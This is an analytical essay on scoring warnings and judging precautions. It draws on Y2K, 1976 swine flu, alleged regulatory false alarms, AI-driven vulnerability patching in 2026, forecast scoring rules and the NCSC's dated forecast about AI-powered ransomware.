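Quiggin's strongest evidence is that unprepared countries and firms also had few serious problems. Italy's official committee on the millennium bug did not meet until February 1999. Months before the deadline, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries had also done little, and they reopened in January without much trouble.

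If the Y2K threat was real, some harm should also have shown up early. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, so their accounts already had to handle dates in 2000. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) says that none of them had serious problems, although repairs were far from complete. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about 1.9 times as many afterwards. Quiggin argued that since nobody had reported any critical system failures in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also none.

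The evidence does not quite justify an estimate of zero. If the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. An average of three in 1999 would imply an average of almost six in later years, which is far short of a collapse. The argument also works only for faults that appear gradually. Gartner expected embedded chips to fail in a burst at midnight, and the absence of critical failures in 1999 could not rule that out. The test results from late 1999 were better evidence about the chips.

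Defenders of the spending have several replies to the argument from Italy.

**Unreported faults.** Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). There is good evidence for this. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some there. In Italy, a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data, and about 20 small towns reported problems. But people too embarrassed to report a billing error still could not hide a national power cut. The committee's list, which it could not fully verify, includes malfunctions at more than 15% of France's small businesses. If that is right, France had a great many faults but no disaster, which supports Quiggin.

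Countries that depended less on computers had less to lose from the Y2K bug. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report from January 2000, says the simplest explanation is that analysts had badly overestimated how much the world relied on computers. This explains much of what happened in the poorest countries. Quiggin considers it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates.

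When a manufacturer corrected its software for American customers, Italian customers could use the corrected version too. Repair tools also improved. In 1996 experts expected the cost of repairs to rise above $4 per line of code, but it eventually fell to a few pennies. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy. Quiggin asks why Australia did not also wait and copy others. The question is fair for one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no repairs to copy.

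The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much Y2K work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

Spending figures support these last two replies. Thomas cites estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how much technology a country had, and Italy spent $97 per line, compared with $195 in the United States. Italy was therefore only partly unprotected. The comparison shows that a country could get through the new year on about half the American rate of spending, or less, since the Americans had also spent heavily in earlier years. It does not show what would have happened with no spending.

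*Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and calls the companies that did without it lucky. Insuring a house that never burns down isn't foolish, but if thousands of uninsured houses also escape fire, the risk was probably low and the premium may have been too high. Similarly, luck is unlikely to explain why a whole country of unprepared companies escaped harm, though it could explain why one did.

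The evidence suggests that repairs to critical systems and widely used software prevented serious local failures and protected many people who had paid nothing for them. It gives little support to the predictions of recession and collapse. Much of the checking of ordinary equipment was probably wasted. Quiggin sat on the board of an Australian government body that was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

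No one knows how much of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because governments never compared the costs with the benefits. Australia's review of its national effort, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, ran to 17 pages. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

The wasted money doesn't prove the original decision was wrong. The Senate committee defended the spending based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, which is the right way to avoid outcome bias. But by the end of 1999, the estimates for chips had fallen at least two-thousandfold, so anyone still paying to check harmless devices had less excuse.

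### An epidemic that did not come

The 1976 swine flu programme is easier to judge. In January that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that scientists had reason to expect an epidemic the next winter, because no new strain had ever appeared without causing one.

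President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme in December, after receiving reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Comparing the two groups showed the vaccine's harm, and the same method can show a precaution's benefits.

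The swine flu epidemic never came, but the vaccine cannot be the reason. It reached only a fifth of the population. Even if it worked perfectly and people mixed at random, that would have stopped an epidemic only if each infected person would otherwise have infected fewer than 1.25 others on average, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A virus that spread so poorly could hardly have repeated the 1918 pandemic. Swine flu also did not reappear that winter in other countries, which the American programme did not protect.

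The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm, but not necessarily careless. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. Counting only money, and assuming vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, the $135 million vaccination program was worth funding if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even with hindsight, that the government overreacted.

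The government had weaker grounds for starting to vaccinate before there was any sign of wider spread. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was clearer evidence of a threat. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and the committee barely discussed the idea. Two small studies had suggested the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. Stockpiling the vaccine would have cost much the same but spared people the side effects. An AI company has a similar choice when it can build a safeguard and keep it ready without switching it on for every customer.

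### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Swine flu is one of the few cases that Hansen and Tickner accept as a false alarm. They collected 88 cases in health and the environment that critics of regulation, such as Aaron Wildavsky, had presented as needless scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied mainly on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

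Their published list gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

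The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, and extra planting in 1971 against a maize disease that did less damage than expected.

The review is a useful corrective to lists of supposed scares, since at least 28 of the 88 dangers were real. Acid rain, for example, which two books had dismissed, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. But the 88 cases are not a random sample of health warnings, so the 4 false alarms among them don't show how often such warnings are false. Nor do they support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers.

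The strict definition of a regulatory false alarm also keeps the number of them low. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because no government restricted it. Only 32 of the cases are settled as either a real risk or a regulatory false alarm, and 4 of these (12.5%) were false alarms. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also unfounded, the share would be 15 out of 43 (35%).

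The largest group is the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner are right that a lack of proven harm does not establish safety. But a warning about a slow or subtle danger could stay in this group for decades and, much like a warning whose harm is said to have been averted, never be counted as false. Their categories also do not measure exaggeration. A risk can be real but far smaller than people were told, as with the year 2000 problem. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

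### Did patching avert attacks in 2026?

The software repairs of 2026 could lead to the same argument as those of 1999. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates. If attackers never make much use of such flaws, Anthropic could say patching averted a disaster while critics say none was coming. Four kinds of evidence would help settle the argument: what the patches removed, how patched and unpatched organisations fared, whether attacks had begun, and what each side predicted.

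The number of flaws repaired is weak evidence of how many attacks were prevented, because a patch prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and exploited the flaw. The flaw in OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and might have stayed hidden for many more. Researchers could run the old software on an isolated network and test how many of a random sample of the repaired flaws they could exploit with the models available to criminals. If they could exploit 1% of the sample, the campaign would have removed about 100 flaws that criminals could have used, out of 10,000 repaired. That would still be worthwhile if some of those flaws could have been used against hospitals or power companies.

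Comparing patched with unpatched organisations is hard because those that install patches quickly tend to be careful in other ways. The invented figures below show break-ins of every kind per 10,000 organisations.

| | Three months before the patches | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Installed them quickly | 100 | 110 |
| Had not installed them | 200 | 280 |

After the patches came out, the quick group had 170 fewer break-ins per 10,000 organisations than the slow group, but it already had half as many before. Break-ins in the slow group rose by 40%. If they had risen by 40% in the quick group too, it would have had 140 instead of 110, so a better estimate is that patching averted 30 break-ins per 10,000 organisations. The count should include every kind of break-in, because attackers who find one flaw closed may use another. A software maker that releases a patch in stages could make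 the comparison fairer by choosing at random who gets it first.

Even this would not show that the whole campaign helped. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch repaired, and then attack organisations that have not installed it. The campaign might therefore have caused some of the 80 extra break-ins in the slow group. Patches installed in a hurry can also break the systems they are meant to protect, as happened at the Pentagon. To show that the campaign prevented more harm than it caused, investigators would need evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws by themselves. The clearest evidence would be attacks that used some of these flaws before the patches came out.

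Failed attacks are the nearest equivalent to the early faults of 1999. If a patched organisation's records show that someone tried to use the repaired flaw, the patch probably stopped a real attack. If patched organisations recorded 1,000 such attempts, and similar attempts succeeded 5% of the time against unpatched ones, the patches would have averted about 50 break-ins. If nobody has tried to use the repaired flaws, even against unpatched decoy systems that researchers put online, there is little reason to think the patches have averted anything so far.

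Both sides should say in advance what they expect. The year 2000 dispute is easier to judge because officials had publicly predicted trouble in unprepared countries and Quiggin had predicted none. Anthropic could predict that, within six months, attackers will use newly found flaws against at least 1% of organisations that have not patched them and against far fewer of those that have. A critic could predict that almost no organisation in either group will be attacked this way. A national agency such as the NCSC could collect reports of attacks and publish the result, whichever side it favoured.

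The evidence so far supports ordinary patching more than the special campaign. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November used old flaws, so patching those flaws probably prevented some break-ins. There is no comparable evidence for the flaws that Mythos found. Attackers may have been unable to find them, or the patches may have arrived in time, and only data on those flaws can show which.

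## How should a warning be scored once its date has passed?

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He was correct 96.6% of the time, but he would have been correct more often if he had never forecast a tornado.

Scoring the probabilities people gave, across all their forecasts instead of only the memorable ones, is fairer than counting correct forecasts. Even then, a few cases in which the harm didn't happen are weak evidence against someone who warned of an unlikely danger. Most AI warnings give no date or probability, so they can't be scored this way. A British government forecast about AI-powered ransomware comes closer than most to being scorable.

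### What Finley's critics noticed

Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. Nearly all his correct forecasts were the 2,680 easy ones, when he forecast no tornado and none came. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult.

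Gilbert proposed leaving out correct forecasts of no tornado, which were easy to make. He divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. Finley detected 55% of the tornadoes and gave false alarms on 2.6% of the other occasions, so he scores 0.52 out of a possible 1. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero under either method.

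Both methods treat Finley's forecasts as a yes or a no, but he only described conditions as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of the favourable forecasts and 0.9% of the unfavourable ones, so one was about 30 times as likely after a favourable forecast. That made the forecasts useful, even though 72% of his warnings were false alarms. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, the army still stopped forecasting tornadoes in 1887 because it believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

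### Scoring probabilities

If Finley had given probabilities, his critics could have checked his calibration, that is, whether the events he gave a 28% chance happened about 28% of the time. But good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of the occasions, so someone who gave a 1.8% chance every time would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to take shelter.

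A proper scoring rule gives credit both for accurate probabilities and for telling dangerous times from safe ones. Two widely used rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both penalties, so lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. The two differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If someone gives an event no chance and it happens, their Brier score for that forecast is 1, but their logarithmic score is infinite, and their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

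Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by being honest. For example, a person who believes the probability is q but announces p should expect a Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The q(1 − q) term is the same whatever they announce, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Some rules that look just as reasonable don't have this property. If a scorer used the plain distance between p and x, someone who thought the harm had a 5% chance of happening would expect to score best by announcing 0%.

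Finley's own results show how much the choice matters.

| How to read the forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts, as a definite yes or no | 0.034 |
| "No tornado" every time | 0.018 |
| Finley's forecasts, as probabilities of 28% and 0.9% | 0.015 |

The probabilities in the last row come from the same results they are scored against, so they slightly overstate Finley's skill. But they suggest that treating "favourable for tornadoes" as "there will be a tornado", as both he and his critics did, was the main reason he scored worse than a forecaster who never gave a warning. People do the same to an AI researcher when they remember a warning of a 5% chance of disaster as a prediction that disaster would happen.

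### What ten quiet outcomes show

Suppose a warner gives each of ten separate dangers a 5% chance of happening this year, while a sceptic gives each of them 0.5%. None of the ten happens. If the dangers are independent, the chance of this outcome was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, by the warner's estimates and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, by the sceptic's. The result therefore favours the sceptic by a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

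| Chance the warner gave each danger | Warner's chance of ten quiet outcomes | How far the result favours the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost 1,000 to 1 |

Consider a warner who gives each of ten independent harms a 5% chance and a sceptic who gives each a 0.5% chance. If none of the harms occurs, a listener who had trusted the two equally should now put the chance that the warner was right at about 39%. The warner has lost credibility but is far from refuted. It would take about 65 such harms in a row failing to occur to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1. A warner who had said 50% would have almost no credibility left after ten.

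Now suppose the warner and the sceptic use the same probabilities for 20 dangers, and one of the 20 happens.

| | Warner (5% each) | Sceptic (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0495 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.199 | 0.270 |

The warner, whose probabilities exactly match what happened, does better on both scores. The difference on the Brier score is tiny, although the sceptic's probabilities were too low by a factor of ten. The one event in 20 that happened brings a large penalty even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, 0.9025 compared with the sceptic's 0.990, and the 19 that didn't happen add almost nothing for either of them. Someone who had said 0% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.05.

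The logarithmic score separates the warner from the sceptic more clearly because it is sensitive to the difference between a small chance and a tiny one. It also translates directly into odds. The one event favours the warner by 10 to 1, and the 19 quiet outcomes favour the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1, so the whole record favours the warner by about 4 to 1.

Over 20 rare dangers, the worse forecaster can easily get the better score. If the warner's probabilities are correct, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 events happens, and then the sceptic wins on both scores. If the sceptic's are correct, there is a 10% chance that at least one happens and the warner wins. Nobody has close to 20 scored probabilities for separate AI catastrophes, so scoring rules can't yet show much about who is good at predicting them. Forecasters could build a record sooner on more common events, such as whether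 a model will pass a given security test by a given month, though skill at predicting these may not carry over to catastrophes.

### When warnings share a cause

The ten dangers are unlikely to be independent if they all involve AI. Suppose each is a different attack that criminals could carry out only with a powerful model that has no safeguards. The warner thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals will get such a model this year, and that each attack would then have a 50% chance of happening. Each danger still has a 5% chance, but the chance that none of them happens rises from 60% to 90%.

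If the sceptic puts the chance of criminals getting the model at 1%, each danger again has a 0.5% chance, and the chance that none happens is 99%. The fact that none of the ten happened now favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1, so the ten failed warnings in effect count as one.

The same caution applies when warnings come true. If five of the ten attacks happened, someone who assumed the attacks were independent would calculate that the result favoured the warner by nearly 80,000 to 1. If the calculation includes their shared cause, the result favours the warner by 10 to 1, because the warner and the sceptic disagreed only about whether criminals would get the model.

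Repeated warnings need similar care. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a shepherd boy warns on three days that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and a wolf comes on the third. If a boy meant a 5% chance each day, 60 days without a wolf would be good evidence against him, because that would happen only about 5% of the time. If he meant 5% a year and repeated the warning daily, 60 days without a wolf would be almost no evidence against him. One reader of the parable also distinguished a standing risk from an alarm that the boy raises whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 5%. To score such an alarm, the villagers would need to know his actual estimate each time, since it might be 6% or 60%.

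### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists sought out economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted, but the official's conviction stood, with a shorter sentence.

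*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the problem with judging forecasters only on disasters that occurred. The researchers simulated 10,000 outcomes, most ordinary and a few extreme. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, whom they called the extremist, added a large constant to that forecast every time, so that it was always far too high.

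The extremist, who predicted calamity every time, had an average error of 2.51 over all outcomes, compared with 0.64 for the best forecaster. But on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

The same thing happens with the 20 dangers above if an alarmist joins in and gives each of them a 90% chance.

| | Average Brier score over all 20 | Brier score on the one that happened |
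|---|---|---|
| Warner (5%) | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| Sceptic (0.5%) | 0.0495 | 0.990 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The alarmist is by far the worst of the three overall but looks brilliant to anyone who checks only the disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who knows this has a reason to exaggerate. The forecaster becomes famous if the disaster happens, and nobody evaluates the forecast if it doesn't.

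So far, people have mostly judged AI warnings after quiet periods, which favours those who always predict that nothing will happen. The bias would reverse after a catastrophe. Reporters would look for people who had predicted it, and would find some who had predicted one every year. People who had honestly estimated a 5% chance would look as though they had missed it.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by the probability stated, never by the outcome. For example, a scorer could collect every AI danger that someone gave a 5% chance and count how many occurred. People who care mainly about disasters can also use proper scoring rules that give more weight to extreme outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues applied such rules to their simulation, the best forecaster again came first.

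They also found that the dilemma disappears when events are predictable enough, because a good forecaster then beats the extremist even when only the disasters are scored. AI catastrophes are unlikely to be that predictable. The practical answer is to record warnings when people make them, including the low probabilities and the reassurances, so that nobody has to piece the record together after a disaster from the best-looking quotations.

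### "It was safe last time"

Some critics count every safe release of a new AI model as a failed warning. The blogger Scott Alexander answers them in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

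The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. It made sense to be careful at each step because nobody knew which dose would be dangerous. Alexander applies this reasoning to a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Opponents said safety advocates had already worried about two smaller sizes of model that turned out to be safe. He replies that AI will presumably be able to hack important systems at some point, so it is worth checking each time, even if the first several checks find nothing.

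Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose. If it isn't, the first dose to kill is equally likely to be any of ten increasing doses.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that the next dose kills | Chance that any of the remaining doses kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 41% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | – | 0% |

Three safe doses give the patient reason to take the doctor's general theory less seriously, even though they don't make the fourth dose safer and its risk has in fact gone up slightly. Ten safe doses refute the theory. If the doctor then moves the start of the danger to the eleventh dose, and later to the twelfth, no result could ever count against the theory, so the warning gives no information about the drug.

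Alexander accepts a limit of this kind. He imagines Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. He argues that dictatorship doesn't become more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. How much they count depends on the probability she gave.

His argument is stronger for predictions about what AI can do than for predictions about the harm it will cause. AI models have kept getting more capable, and by 2026 the best ones could take over simulated company networks, so people were right to keep checking for that ability. But a more capable model with better safeguards may be less dangerous than its predecessor. Someone who says that catastrophe must come eventually therefore needs a separate argument for why precautions won't keep pace.

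### Do AI safety advocates have many failed predictions?

When accused of crying wolf, advocates of AI safety often ask which prediction failed. Their best-known public statements contain few predictions that critics can check. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May gave neither a date nor a probability for a catastrophe. The same year, Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a prediction nobody can mark as a failure before 2043.

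In December 2024, a supporter of AI safety work asked Twitter users for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had already failed, and concluded that no reply contained one. This is weak evidence because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them were probably sympathetic, and the person who asked also judged the replies.

The replies did turn up some doubtful calls for regulation. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, with no sign of such a threat. Proposing a rule is different from predicting disaster without it, but anyone who proposes a costly rule is claiming that the danger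 justifies the cost, and critics can fairly say that this claim looks wrong in hindsight.

The advocates' claim is probably true of their most prominent statements, but it is a poor defence. They have few failed predictions of catastrophe mainly because they have made few that could have failed by now, so their record is neither bad nor good. Clark admits that forecasters of AI harm have done badly on timing, scale and severity, which suggests that more precise predictions would have produced more failures.

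Collecting only failed forecasts, or only successful ones, is unfair because it selects forecasts by outcome, a mistake that Lerch and colleagues warn against. A scorer should start with every dated claim, including claims about what models would be able to do, on which the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos held up fairly well. The scorer should also include the critics' forecasts, though a sceptic who says only that the danger is "overblown" is as hard to score as an advocate who says only that it is "serious".

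The deadline for Amodei's prediction about a botnet is September 2027, though its wording is open to interpretation. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade has both a date and a rough probability, but it is almost useless for scoring. A 10% risk would still leave a 90% chance that the decade passes without extinction, and if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecast. People who hold such views could make their forecasts easier to judge by also predicting the steps they expect before a catastrophe.

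### A British forecast with a date

*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC called an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 "highly likely". In British intelligence work, "highly likely" is defined as a probability of about 80% to 90%. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven such terms with their ranges and explains that analysts use words because exact figures would make their judgements look more precise than they are.

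The forecast can be scored because the meanings are fixed. If a scorer uses 85%, the middle of the range, the NCSC will get a Brier score of 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Using 80% or 90% instead would change the penalty for a wrong forecast to 0.64 or 0.81.

Some headlines left out the probability. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) made the attacks certain in its headline and "likely" in its text. On the official scale, "likely" means 55% to 75%, which is lower than the NCSC's own estimate. If no attack comes, people who read only the headlines will remember a definite prediction that failed, although the NCSC had allowed a 10% to 20% chance of no attack.

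The scale cannot make a vague event precise. The table compares the ransomware forecast with three earlier judgements. One comes from the NCSC's first assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks (January 2024), and two come from its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term and range | What the NCSC judged | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (95% or more) | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years (January 2024) | Hardly. It gives no amount, and attacks can rise for other reasons |
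| Highly likely (80–90%) | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (November 2026) | Yes, once someone settles a few definitions |
| Realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag or do not change (May 2025) | No. "More vulnerable" has no measure |
| Unlikely (25–35%) | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 (May 2025) | Only if the scorer knows whether tests count |

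The score for the last judgement depends on which attacks count. By the autumn of 2026, AI models had broken into practice company networks without human help. If such tests count, the event judged unlikely has arguably happened already. If only attacks by real criminals or spies count, a scorer would need evidence that no person had guided an attack from start to finish, and victims can rarely provide that.

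Horne's November remark about a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents is even harder to score, because "real prospect" isn't one of the seven terms. A listener might take it to mean a "realistic possibility", which is just under even odds, or something much more alarming.

### What a warning needs

To be scored, a warning needs an event, a date, a probability, any conditions that apply, and someone to judge the outcome. The ransomware forecast has most of these.

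| Element | What the NCSC gave | What a scorer would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Whether malware that AI only helped to write counts, and whether a failed attack does |
| Date | By 2028 | Whether this means the start or the end of 2028 |
| Probability | "Highly likely" | Which figure between 80% and 90% to use |
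| Condition | None in news reports of the forecast | What to do if new defences stop the attacks |
| Judge | None in news reports of the forecast | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028 could easily decide the result. The press release's "within two years" implies a deadline of about November 2028, which would give attackers ten more months than one at the start of the year. The agency could clarify the deadline in one sentence now, while nobody knows which date would suit it.

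The condition matters because the government is acting on the threat. It has announced £60 million for AI agents that detect and respond to attacks, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). If no attack comes, officials may say that these defences prevented it, and comparing protected with unprotected organisations could help test that claim. But the NCSC knew about the spending when it made its forecast. Unless the NCSC says otherwise, a scorer should assume that the 80% to 90% estimate already allows for defences the government had announced, and count the absence of an attack in 2028 against the forecast.

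A warner who wants to avoid that can state the condition beforehand, for example "if hospitals have not replaced their old software by June 2027, there is a 30% chance of a shutdown by the end of that year". If the hospitals do replace it, the forecast is void and counts as neither a success nor a failure. To keep this from becoming an excuse, the warner also has to say how to check whether the condition was met. If nearly all of a warner's forecasts turn out void, too few can be scored to judge the warner's record.

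A scorer should also keep earlier forecasts when forecasters change their minds. In June 2026, Horne's judgement for 2028 was that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The November forecast about ransomware was more specific and gave a higher probability, but the June one should stay in the record. Otherwise the agency could drop any forecast that was going badly.

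The NCSC is well placed to know whether the attack has happened. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of the incidents nationally significant. But, like Finley, it would be judging its own forecasts, and it may have to keep some of the evidence secret. A small panel of outsiders with security clearance could judge each forecast when it came due and publish the result, even if it could not publish the reasons.

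Such a panel would learn more from all the agency's "highly likely" judgements than from the ransomware forecast alone. If 20 independent events each had an 85% chance, about 17 should happen, and all 20 would happen only 4% of the time. A perfect record would therefore suggest the agency had been too cautious and should have used "almost certain" more often.

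## At what point should an AI early-warning system sound the alarm?

Someone has to decide how likely a danger must be before a hospital or an AI company acts on it, even when a forecast of "highly likely" can be scored. The threshold depends on what the action costs and how much harm it would prevent. A cheap check can be worth making for a danger with a 1% chance, while a delay that costs hundreds of millions of dollars needs stronger evidence.

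Frequent false alarms could make people stop listening, which is a reason to warn less often. But evidence from weather warnings suggests this effect is too small to justify a strict threshold on its own. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both chose sensitive thresholds, strengthening their safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Further tests confirmed OpenAI's suspicion within a month.

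### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if the danger is real. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L.

The cost-loss ratio is C ÷ L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If a $1 million safeguard would prevent half of an attack's $200 million damage, L is $100 million and the ratio is 1 to 100.

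When a harm would cost 100 times as much as responding to a warning, a warning is worth giving once the harm has a 1% chance of happening. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and every warning concerns a 1% danger, 99 in 100 will be false alarms. Responding to all 100 costs as much as the one real event would have, so 1% is the break-even point. Some warnings will concern more likely dangers, which lowers the share of false alarms. If forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the forecaster warned of everything above 1%, only about half the warnings would be false alarms.

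Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has used the story of the boy who cried wolf to defend people who warn about AI. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Grace also objects to the assumption that people get only one chance to raise an alarm, because people who believe this will save it for a danger that nobody could dispute.

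One reader replied that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different ratios. If the shepherd's is 1 to 100 and the neighbours' is 1 to 10, the neighbours should come only if at least one call in ten is real. If the shepherd follows his own ratio, they will soon stop coming, with good reason. Grace's arithmetic is correct, but it can be used to decide when to warn only if the people who bear the burden of responding are also the people who benefit.

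Someone issuing warnings could pay listeners for the trouble of responding, or tell them the probability of harm and let them decide for themselves. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) favours giving probabilities, because a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning has to guess what responding would cost each listener. Participants in the road-salt experiment also made better decisions when they were told the probability.

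### When people stop listening

Roulston and Smith assign dollar values to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Responding to an alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore raise the alarm when the chance of a wolf reaches 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms would then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two-thirds had been false.

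To see what a forecaster should do about such villagers, Roulston and Smith assumed that people respond less when the warning threshold is lower, because more of the warnings are then false. If a share q of people respond, the average cost after a warning is

qC + (1 − q)pL.

In the simplest version of the model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the share of people who respond to a warning equals the threshold for issuing it, so half respond if forecasters warn at 50%. When precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is about 58%, but it would be close to zero if everyone always responded. Britain's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule.

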